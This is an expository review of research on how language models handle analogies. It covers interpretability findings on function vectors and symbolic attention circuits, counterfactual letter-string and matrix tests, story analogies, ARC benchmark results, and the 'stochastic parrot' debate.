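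The evidence for this is weaker than the famous example suggests. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) review the criticisms. The computed point is often closest to one of the three words in the question, and the usual procedure returns "queen" only because it excludes those words. Peterson and colleagues (2020) found that simple similarity, such as picking a word close to the third word, accounted for the full range of people's answers better than parallelograms did.

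Liu and colleagues asked whether the theory was wrong or people were not very good at producing analogies. They gave 846 of the same problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had people rate answers from both groups on a seven-point scale. Five of the six models got higher average ratings than the human participants, though the largest difference was 0.18 points. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ?", the models' answer "shock" was rated 6.38, and the best human answer, "chaos", was rated 5.62. The models' advantage came from a long tail of poor human answers and disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. Higher-rated answers tended to be rarer words and to form better parallelograms.

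Those parallelograms were in GloVe, a separate set of word vectors from 2014, so the finding is a correlation between the models' answers and the geometry of another system. It supports the theory as a description of what makes a word analogy good, but it isn't evidence that the models add and subtract vectors.

Function vectors are better evidence, because researchers can insert them into the network and see whether its answers change. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) explains the method, which comes from Todd and colleagues (2024). The researcher gives a model many prompts with pairs such as "hot → cold, big → small", and uses patching to find the attention heads that contribute most to the right answers. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector for antonyms. If the researcher adds it to the network's vectors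 while the model processes "fast:" with no examples, the model can answer "slow". In Opiełka and colleagues' tests, function vectors worked without examples about 50% of the time in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and 58% in the 70-billion-weight version.

So a single vector can make a model apply a relation to a new word, which is most of what a proportional analogy requires. But the vector contains more than the relation. Opiełka and colleagues compared function vectors for antonyms and for categories (as in "table → furniture") across English prompts, prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The vectors for English and French antonyms were similar, but the multiple-choice vectors for antonyms and categories clustered together, so the format of the question affected the grouping more than the relation did.

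They then selected heads by a different criterion, whether a head's outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same. They added the outputs of the three best heads to get what they call a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. When a prompt mixed antonyms with translations, adding the antonym vector made the model more likely to answer with an antonym, and a vector taken from French worked about as well on English as one taken from English. A vector taken from multiple-choice questions had almost no effect. Without any examples in the prompt, concept vectors worked much less well than function vectors.

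Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied relations between concepts instead. They had models name things from descriptions, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 88% of the time. From the middle layers onward, the arrangement of the concepts stayed much the same even when the examples changed. To test whether the model uses this arrangement, they took the difference between two concepts' representations under one set of examples and added it under another set. They conclude from this and other interventions that the arrangement helps to determine the answer. However, each difference was reapplied only to the same two concepts, so this doesn't test whether one direction works for many pairs.

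### No single "successor"

Opiełka and colleagues also looked in Llama 3.1 for concept vectors for "next" and "previous", the relations that Copycat's puzzles depend on. They used familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday, a → b) and rows of unrelated letters or words in which the answer came just after a marker. If the model had one concept of "next", some attention head should produce similar outputs for all of these.

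They found no such head. No head scored above 0.16 for "next" and "previous", while the best head for antonyms, categories and translation scored 0.75. The outputs grouped by type of list and by whether the items were letters or words. Yet the larger model got 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the rows right, so it evidently solved them another way. Copycat, by contrast, uses one "successor" node for both letters and group lengths.

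This finding is correlational, and it covers only concepts represented as directions. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the model might represent "next" in a more complicated way that their method can't detect. They connect the result with the model's poor performance on letter puzzles in reordered alphabets. The two results are consistent, but they don't prove that the missing concept causes the poor performance.

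### Variables made of attention

Experiments with random tokens give clearer evidence of abstraction, because the tokens themselves provide no clue to the answer. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts like this:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The answer is "ks", since the third item repeats the first. Yang and colleagues call this pattern ABA, and in their other pattern, ABB, the third item repeats the second. Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right after two examples. An ordinary induction head doesn't help here, because "ixe" hasn't occurred before, so there is no following token to copy.

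According to Yang and colleagues, the model solves the problem in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third item of each example with the items before it. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac". The value that the head copies from there mainly represents a position in the row and not the token itself. The output therefore amounts to "same as the first item", which serves as the variable A.
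2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to the third items of the earlier examples and predict that A comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that has the role of A in the current row, "ks", and raise its score.

The main test used pairs of prompts whose examples end in the same token but follow different patterns, such as "iac, ilege, iac" and "ilege, iac, iac". The final "iac" has the role of A in the first and B in the second. Patching the output of heads in the early and middle layers from one prompt into the other shifted the model toward the other pattern's answer, which should not happen if those heads carried only the token's identity. In a second test, the pattern stayed the same but the tokens in the last row were swapped, and the heads that mattered were in late layers.

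Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. When Yang and colleagues removed the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed other heads, it fell to zero only when almost none were left. A classifier trained on the abstraction heads' outputs distinguished the two patterns with more than 98% accuracy on new tokens. The outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the variables are not perfectly abstract.

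Yang and colleagues found all three types of head in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested. GPT-2 models did badly on the task and showed no robust evidence of abstraction heads. Patching experiments found the same three stages in letter strings with successor and predecessor relations, and in word analogies with synonyms and antonyms. Many of the heads that handled repeated tokens also handled letter strings, but the overlap with word analogies was low. The network therefore seems to implement the same method several times with different parts, rather than use one general-purpose analogy circuit. This is compatible with the missing concept of "next", since a model can have a circuit for successors in letter strings that shares little with its method for days of the week.

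The circuit also helps explain function vectors. The more a head contributed to symbolic induction, the more it tended to contribute to function vectors (a correlation of 0.86), whereas there was almost no relationship with ordinary induction heads (0.11). *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested the connection by intervening in a small model, Gemma 2-2B. With no examples, the model followed the ABA pattern 1% of the time. Adding a function vector raised this to 86%. With the vector still in place, removing nine retrieval heads lowered it to 13%. The vector evidently specifies which variable to use, and later heads are still needed to retrieve the token.

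Wessel also patched heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, which raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the symbolic induction heads worked equally well whether or not the two prompts shared tokens. In Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, patching into one-example prompts was about a third to a half less effective when the prompts shared no tokens. The smaller models therefore seem to mix the abstract pattern with information about the particular examples.

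This is good evidence for proportional analogy, because the network extracts a relation from cases in the prompt and applies it to a case with entirely different parts. After that, the process looks more like following a rule, since Wessel's vector could replace the examples altogether. Gentner's continuum from analogies to general laws seems to describe reasonably well what happens between the early and late layers.

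It is weaker evidence for structure mapping. In Gentner's theory, the hard part is finding which elements correspond, such as the nucleus and the sun. Here the prompt's layout already shows this, because the third item in one row always corresponds to the third item in the next. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads mainly represented an item's position in its row, which suggests that the heads depend on this layout.

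### Why some networks learn variables

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on only the ABA and ABB patterns. To detect variables, they took the average difference between the network's vectors for the two patterns and added it at the third item of an example. They then measured how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer, which they call the flip rate.

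In one experiment, Li and Webb varied how many tokens had a fixed role, appearing only as A or only as B. All the networks were almost perfectly accurate on new prompts like those they had trained on. But the flip rate was 98% when every token could take either role, and close to zero when every token had a fixed one. Networks with fixed roles and a vocabulary of 100 tokens also failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, as one would expect if they had learned only which tokens go where. Fixed-role networks with larger vocabularies passed that test.

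More varied training had similar effects elsewhere. With 100 tokens, the flip rate once the network had learned the task was 5% for two patterns and 95% for ten. Some networks with small vocabularies developed variables only when training continued long after they had become accurate.

The architecture mattered much less. A network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer to become accurate. Attention therefore isn't necessary for this kind of abstraction.

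These experiments are the clearest demonstration so far that next-token prediction can produce either variables or a set of token habits, depending on the training text, and that which one it produced can't be determined from accuracy on familiar material. Ordinary text is extremely varied, which should favor variables. But these networks were small and had one narrow task, and they reproduced only the first of Yang and colleagues' three stages. They applied the pattern to the last row differently, by gradually rotating the vectors across layers.

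### Finding a relation and failing to use it

Models look less capable on analogies between real things. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-13b, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ?". It kept only problems where the model knew who wrote both books but couldn't produce the answer, here "George Orwell", from "*1984* is to" alone. A wrong answer therefore meant that the model had failed to use the analogy, since it already knew the author.

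Lee and colleagues first blocked attention from the end of the prompt to each earlier part. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" hurt the model's answers most, and blocking "*Persuasion*" had little effect, so the model seems to collect the information it needs from the first pair at "Jane Austen". They then decoded the vectors into words and found facts about the authors and books whether or not the model answered correctly, but the relation "author of" appeared much less often when it failed.

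Two interventions suggest that a missing relation is only part of the problem. Replacing the first pair with one from a problem that the model had solved corrected between 32% and 38% of the failures, depending on the model. For the remaining failures, Lee and colleagues copied the vector from the second item ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the word "as", which corrected 26% to 38% of them. In those cases the information was already in the network but hadn't reached the place where the model needed it. The second range is somewhat generous, because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. People usually find it harder to identify a relation, and can apply it fairly easily once they have.

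A second experiment came closer to structure mapping. Lee and colleagues gave models a story and two candidates to choose from: an analogous story that shared few words with it and a distractor with similar nouns. At each layer, they counted the pairs of tokens, one from each of two stories, that were each other's closest match. In one analogous pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly, the original story had more of these matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor had more matches in most layers.

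That resembles the one-to-one correspondence that structure mapping requires. But structure mapping's more distinctive requirement is that the counterparts play the same roles in matching relations, and counting matching tokens doesn't show whether they do. The result is also correlational, because Lee and colleagues didn't change the alignment to see whether the choice changed with it.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Models Know More Than They Say* that models sometimes represent analogies that they can't use when prompted. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights on ranking passages by how closely each paralleled a given passage. For parallel phrases in the sermons of Augustine, a probe of the smallest model's vectors scored 0.93 out of a possible 1, but the same model scored only 0.18 when prompted to rank the phrases.

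This gap is poor evidence of hidden knowledge about analogy. Parallel phrases in a sermon tend to be next to each other, and a method that used only distance in the text scored 0.98. The probe could have used position too, whereas the prompts listed the phrases in random order to remove that clue.

The results for stories are more informative. The task was to find stories that illustrated the same proverb, and both the probe and the prompted Llama models scored about 0.35. Comparing the stories' vectors directly scored 0.32, so the probe found hardly anything beyond overall similarity. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when prompted. They evidently do something that the small Llama models don't, but the study includes no measurements of their internal vectors, so its results don't show what that is.

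### From recall to fluid analogy

The mechanisms correspond to the five operations roughly as follows:

| Mechanism | Closest operation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | Completion by similarity | The formula itself |
| Induction head | Verbatim recall, from the current text | Intervention |
| Concept induction head | Completion by similarity of meaning | Intervention |
| Function vector | Applying the relation in a proportional analogy | Intervention |
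| Three-stage symbolic circuit | Proportional analogy | Intervention |
| Matching tokens across stories | Structure mapping, in part | Correlation |

No mechanism in the table is fluid analogy. To demonstrate fluid analogy, an experimenter would have to show that a network describes xyz one way and then switches to another description because the first failed, as Copycat did. Patching the old description back in should then restore the old answer.

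A single prediction may not allow this, because if a problem with the network's description emerges in a late layer, the network can't return to an early one to revise it. Revision is possible over many tokens, but the circuits in the table come from experiments on single predictions in fairly small open models, without a chain of thought. These experiments therefore leave out multi-token generation, where fluid analogy is most likely to occur.

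## How language models do on analogy problems built to be unfamiliar

A language model may have memorised the answer to "abc becomes abd; ijk becomes ?" from its training data, so a better test changes the puzzle. For example, the experimenter can announce a new alphabet in which t comes straight after k. The relation is still "next letter", but the right answer changes from ijl to ijt. Researchers call this a counterfactual task, meaning a familiar task with a convention altered so that memorised answers don't help.

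An unfamiliar alphabet should cause a solver to fail if it recalls common answers, but not if it carries the relation over. The test is imperfect because a strange alphabet also makes a problem harder to keep track of, so most of the experiments include people working with the same alphabet for comparison.

### Copycat's puzzles on GPT-3

In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* (2020), Mitchell tried Copycat's puzzles on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. It did terribly at first, but began to answer correctly once she put spaces between the letters, as several people had told her to. Without spaces, several letters can end up in one token, so the early failures had little to do with analogy.

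Mitchell then ran each prompt five times. GPT-3 couldn't solve the puzzles without a solved example in the prompt. With one example, it answered ijl in all five trials, but it couldn't apply the same change to a longer string until the prompt contained three solved puzzles of different lengths. It never found jyyqqqq, where the lengths of the groups go from 1-2-3 to 1-2-4. It did solve sststu, which Mitchell reads as s, st, stu, answering sststuv every time. That success is less impressive because continuing the alphabet after "stu" gives the same string.

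She had a similar suspicion, that GPT-3 might have been copying patterns from the earlier answers and ignoring the "abc becomes abd" part, but she didn't test this. She also thought that needing solved examples defeated the purpose, since people make analogies without first studying solved ones.

### Scores at human level

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion about a later version of GPT-3. The study gave the model no solved examples (zero-shot) and compared it with 57 UCLA students. GPT-3 matched or beat the students' average on most types of problem.

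Some of the letter puzzles required applying a change in letters to a very different domain. For example, if p q r becomes p q s, then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues also invented a task, the digit matrix, to make recall less likely. One matrix has the rows 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 ?. The missing digit is 5, because every row and column contains the same three digits.

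These were good reasons to doubt that GPT-3 was reciting answers, but the letter puzzles still used the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that a model might have learned to solve such puzzles from its training data. They tried GPT-3 on a shuffled alphabet, sometimes with steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one type of transformation. They used the human scores only to check that their problems were reasonable, not as a standard for GPT-3.

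### Shuffled alphabets, moved gaps and reworded stories

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the most systematic version of this test. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from non-letter symbols. Each prompt included the full alphabet. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as well as 263 people recruited online, each of whom tried 14 problems.

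They also altered the digit matrices, moving the gap away from the bottom right corner in some and replacing the digits with symbols in others. For the story problems, where the task is to choose which of two stories is the better analogy to a third, they switched the order of the options and reworded the correct one.

| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest type | 75% | 45% |
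| Letter strings, one added complication | 36% | 27% |
| Digit matrices, original | 72% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, gap moved | 77% | 48% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, correct option first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct option second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, correct option reworded | 70% | 72% |

The letter-string figures are averages across ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with all three kinds, while the models did worse with shuffled alphabets and worst with symbols. Some problems added complications, such as reversing the target or doubling its letters. With three complications, people got only 26% right and GPT-4 20%, so the hardest problems are little help in comparing them.

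GPT-3 got 49% on the simplest letter strings, slightly more than GPT-4, and also did slightly better on the original problems. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the later models' training beyond text completion may have hurt their performance on these problems.

On the matrix problems, replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference, as Webb and colleagues would have predicted. But moving the gap lowered GPT-4's score by about 33 points, even though it correctly located the gap in all nine cases. One plausible reason is that a gap in the last cell turns the puzzle into a text to continue, which is what pretraining trains the model to do, while a gap in the middle requires it to use cells that come after the gap.

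The story results are weaker evidence because there were only 18 stories. GPT-4's preference for the first option is still a bad sign, because the order of the options has nothing to do with which story is the better analogy.

### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb and colleagues had already replied to Hodel and West, and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's work. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), they argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position in a list. Language models were known to be bad at counting, so they might fail these problems even if they could make analogies.

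One of their problems uses a shuffled alphabet that starts with x y l k w b f z t, continues with n j r q a h v g m, and ends with u o p d i c s e.

The puzzle is "q a h v becomes q a h m; k w b f becomes ?", and a solver can proceed as follows:

1. Compare the first two strings. Only the last letter has changed, from v to m.
2. Find v in the alphabet. The next letters are g and m, so the change is a move of two places.
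3. Find f. The next letters are z and t, so f becomes t and the answer is k w b t.

A solver that just copied the new letter would answer k w b m. One that moved two places in the ordinary alphabet would answer k w b h.

Webb and colleagues gave such problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It had no instructions to use code or pay attention to positions, but on this problem it wrote a short Python program that numbered the letters from 0. The program gave v the number 15 and m the number 17, and from this GPT-4 derived the rule that the last letter moves up by two. It then used the program to add 2 to f's number, 6, and look up letter 8, which is t.

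When GPT-4 could run code, it did about as well as people. Judging from the error counts, it solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Its accuracy was nearly identical on a second alphabet that Webb and colleagues invented for the test, so memorized answers can't explain its performance. Without code, it did much worse.

This shows that GPT-4 could find a relation in an alphabet it had never encountered, describe the relation correctly and apply it to new letters. Its earlier failures therefore did not come from a general inability to do this.

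Comparing the runs with and without code doesn't settle whether counting was the main obstacle. Without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while with code it usually wrote out a long chain of thought as well. Either the code or the written reasoning could have helped. There is some evidence that counting mattered, though it comes from a very small sample. In one set of ten problems, GPT-4 reasoned in writing but mostly didn't use code to measure the step. It took the step to be one when it was two, and got nine problems wrong. On the tenth, it used code and got the right answer.

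Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. A solver can find the letter after v in an altered alphabet without knowing that v is sixteenth, and Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the letter puzzles to keep arithmetic out. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 for the next letter in an altered alphabet, it was right every time, including with symbols, and it was right at least 97% of the time about the letter before. So for problems with a step of one, GPT-4 could find the right letter when asked directly but often failed when that lookup was part of an analogy.

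Both sides may be partly right. Even if finding the relation and looking up two letters in an unfamiliar list are each easy, doing both in a single prediction is hard. Writing the steps down, in words or in code, would then remove most of the difficulty. Testing this directly would require a run with written reasoning and no code, which none of these experiments included.

### What the mistakes look like

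A wrong answer to a letter puzzle often follows a different analogy from the intended one. In one of Webb and colleagues' problems, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet. Applying that rule to h r q a j gives the expected answer, j r q a h. But the example also swaps the second and fourth letters, which would turn h r q a j into h a q r j. This second rule is less abstract but fits the example equally well.

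Lewis and Mitchell sorted samples of the wrong answers by hand:

| Type of error | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows another valid rule | 39% | 6% | 22% |
| Applies a rule that doesn't fit the example | 15% | 31% | 33% |
| Related to the target, but no rule apparent | 34% | 55% | 43% |
| Unrelated to the target | 13% | 8% | 3% |

People's wrong answers were far more likely than either model's to have a good reason behind them. When the models misapplied a rule, they reversed the string, kept going through the alphabet, or used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. Very few people did any of these. Relying on familiar text would lead a model to use the ordinary alphabet, but that was only one of many kinds of mistake.

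With code, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed another valid rule, close to the human figure. Most of these errors came from problems where one letter of a sequence is out of place and the solver has to correct it. GPT-4 got all 20 of these problems wrong by the official key, but 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule, so counting those 16 as failures of analogy would be harsh.

Wessel gave a smaller model, Gemma 2-2B, problems in the ordinary alphabet in which the first letter changes to its predecessor, as when b c d becomes a c d. The model had more trouble applying this relation than copying letters. After two examples, it always got the unchanged third letter right but got the changed letter right only 24% of the time.

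### From words to symbols

Letter puzzles use letters in both halves of the analogy. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, instead used problems in which the solver has to carry a relation between meanings over to meaningless symbols. If "dog" goes with X, "puppy" with x and "cat" with Y, then "kitten" should go with y. They tested several models and 194 Brown University students, most of them undergraduates. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B did not do significantly worse than the students on the basic version of the problems.

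A solver could get that item right from the letters alone, by noticing that X, x, Y calls for y. So Musker and colleagues built a version in which the letters aren't enough:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| pants | H # H |
| glove | X # X |
| torso | V |
| foot | Z |
| head | M |
| shirt | V # V |
| hat | ? |

The torso and the shirt show that a piece of clothing doubles the symbol of the body part it covers. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who ignored the words would choose it about one time in four. People and Claude 3 got about 70% of such problems right, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35%.

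In a second study, the symbols depended on facts about each word. "Horse" and "dog" were paired with four asterisks, "chicken" with two exclamation marks and "bee" with six. The number of symbols is the animal's number of legs, and the type of symbol separates mammals from other animals, so "human" should get two asterisks. The prompt doesn't mention legs or mammals, so the solver has to pick out those two properties from everything it knows about horses and bees. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter criticized other models of analogy for leaving out this step. Claude 3 was about as good as people in all four versions of the task. GPT-4 did better than people when the symbols depended on two properties that weren't numbers, such as gender and generation (about 70% against 40%), but scored only 20% to 30% when it had to produce the right number of symbols. Musker and colleagues attribute the low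 scores to trouble with counting, which supports Webb and colleagues' point that a model can fail an analogy problem for reasons other than poor analogical reasoning.

Counting doesn't explain everything they found. When they reordered the word pairs, people did as well as before, but all three models did significantly worse. They also replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", which a solver can ignore. People scored about 15 percentage points lower than on the basic version, while Claude 3 scored about 50 points lower and GPT-4 about 60. Yet both models could complete the symbols well when there were no words.

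The models kept treating words as meaningful when they weren't, which is almost the opposite of relying on surface patterns. People soon stopped doing this. But when only the last word was unrelated, so that the others seemed to mean something, people's scores fell by about 50 points compared with the version without words.

### Stories with the same causes

Letter puzzles and symbols are very different from the analogies people use in arguments. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) reused 18 story problems from a 1993 study by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, which Webb and colleagues had used earlier.

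In one story, a principal raises his own salary but refuses to raise the teachers' pay, and an angry teacher burns down his office. Both options are about a sailor who wants a holiday, a captain who takes one, and a dynamite attack on the captain's cabin. In the correct option, the captain's unfairness provokes the attack, while in the other, the sailor attacks out of impatience before the captain has announced anything. Because the events are nearly the same, the solver has to compare their causes to choose correctly.

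The larger Llama 3.1 model got 85% right, the same as people, and GPT-4o got 82%. When the models first wrote hints about the stories, their scores rose to 92% and 89%. But the models mostly had trouble with different problems than people did. Across the 18 problems, only the small GPT-4o-mini had scores that correlated significantly with people's, and only without the hints.

The stories were meant to separate causal structure from overall similarity, but they do so only partly, so all of these percentages call for caution. Inani and colleagues also took BERT, an older language model, and picked the option whose vector was closer to the original story's. This got 78% right without any attempt to map causes. Lewis and Mitchell had noticed that in many of the problems, the correct option also follows the original story sentence by sentence, which may explain this result.

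### ARC and the models of 2026

All of these models are now old. In 2026 Donvito and Lieto found no systematic assessment of analogy in systems as recent as GPT-5.2. The best recent evidence comes from related puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. This resembles "abc becomes abd; ijk becomes ?" with more examples and a much larger choice of relations.

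Scores have risen quickly. The winner of the 2024 competition on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles, and soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88% on a similar set. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry on the harder ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% in the December 2026 results, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, so the winning score may be weak evidence of how well a language model does when it just reads the puzzle.

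ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games with no stated rules or goal, so it also tests exploration and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with different software, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% that way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing two settings so that the model could retain its reasoning between moves and compact it. In one game, the model went from solving at most the first level to solving all six. A low score on such a test can evidently reflect how the tester connected the model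 to the test rather than what the model can work out.

New puzzles also show that a model can solve some grids in a puzzle but not others, which a single score doesn't show. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside", each with ten new grids to solve instead of the usual one to three. They tested open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

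If the model either had the right rule for a puzzle or didn't, and always applied it correctly, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten about 1% of the time (0.63^10). The actual figure is in between, so the model often solves some of a puzzle's grids and fails on others. It could be using a partial rule, or applying the right rule with errors. It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on those that involve counting (33%) or deciding whether things are the same or different (36%), though Copycat's designers would have regarded sameness as one of the most basic relations.

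### Right answers from unintended rules

An experimenter can ask a model what rule it is using. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell (2025), asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve 480 ConceptARC problems, which are simpler than ARC's, and to state the rule for each one. The models received the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, while people had seen them as pictures. With medium effort and no extra tools, o3 solved 77% of the problems, and people solved 73%.

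One problem shows several objects and asks the solver to remove the top and bottom ones. A human participant and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fits the examples only by coincidence, because the digits are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another problem, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's and Gemini's rules used how often each digit appeared and its numerical order, but still gave the right answer.

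When the models could also run Python, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The stated rules matched the models' answers in more than 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, so they are decent evidence, though not proof, of how the models solved the problems.

The comparison with people is less reliable, because another 19% of the human rules were missing or too vague to classify. If all of those had been unintended, people would have been level with o3. That seems unlikely, but the true gap may well be smaller than 20 points. People also never saw the digits, so the digits couldn't have misled them.

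The result was reversed when the problems were shown as images, where grading only the answers would have underestimated o3. Given images and Python, it solved only 29% of the problems but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often found the intended rule but couldn't apply it, partly because the models had trouble reading the size of the grid.

### When the method isn't a human one

Musker and colleagues think that a system which reliably solves problems like theirs, without memorising them, should count as competent at analogy even if it works differently from a person. They add that researchers can't decide by experiment alone whether competence requires a human-like mechanism, because the answer depends on what they want to use the word "competence" for. Donvito and Lieto want to explain human thought, so the difference in mechanism matters a great deal to them. They compare language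 models to aeroplanes, which fly by different means from birds and so don't explain how birds fly. But aeroplanes do fly, and a language model could likewise make analogies even if it is a poor model of how people make them.

The answer to that question depends on whether the method uses the relation itself or something that happens to go with it. GPT-4's Python program handles a shuffled alphabet very differently from how a person does, but it would work for any order of letters, so it does carry over the relation. Gemini's rule about colour digits is a shortcut that would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

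In a preliminary test of GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves the grids and rules the same. Accuracy was substantially lower on both sets. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. It's also possible that rows of punctuation are harder for a model to read, as letters without spaces were for GPT-3.

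## The objection that prediction is statistical and not algorithmic

The Python program that GPT-4 wrote for shuffled alphabets was an algorithm, but critics object that the network that wrote it is not. By an algorithm they mean a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. Column addition is one, since its short list of steps works even on numbers that nobody has ever added. A predictor fits the frequencies of its training text, and nothing in the loss formula requires it to be right about rare cases or to keep working on longer inputs.

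The objection is serious because a finite set of examples never determines a rule. Ten million correct sums of numbers with up to six digits are consistent with column addition, but also with a procedure that fails on longer numbers.

### Parrots and look-up tables

The best-known version of this objection comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors, who called language models "stochastic parrots". They defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". The 2026 essay *Stochastic Parrots* repeats this definition. In a lecture covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one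 to asking a Magic 8 Ball.

The look-up table is an older comparison. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its replies in them. He argued that the machine would have no intelligence, even though it could talk perfectly well.

For real text, the nearest thing to Block's machine is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it by counting:

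P(next word | last n − 1 words) = count(last n − 1 words, then next word) / count(last n − 1 words)

Long sequences of words seldom recur, so in practice n-gram models stop at n = 4 or 5, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). A model with n = 3 would continue "London is the biggest city in" using only the last two words, "city in".

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds seven claims behind the parrot label, and two of them concern algorithms. One is that a language model is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on a limited stretch of what came before. The essay calls this claim dead because transformers learn rich internal representations. Strictly speaking, a transformer with a limited context is a Markov chain too. But that context can be as long as a book, and the transformer computes its probabilities instead of looking them up, so calling it a Markov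 chain explains very little about how it works.

The other claim is that a model's competence is a surface pattern that will break down on unfamiliar inputs. Experiments can test this, and arithmetic is a fair test because the critics proposed it themselves. A commenter under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls an earlier paper's claim that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM".

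### What "statistical" describes

Suppose a programmer generates millions of random programs, tests each one on a thousand sums, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The selection is entirely statistical, but the surviving program might be an algorithm for column addition. Training a network is a similar but far more efficient search. A network can therefore be statistical in how training selected its weights and algorithmic in what those weights compute.

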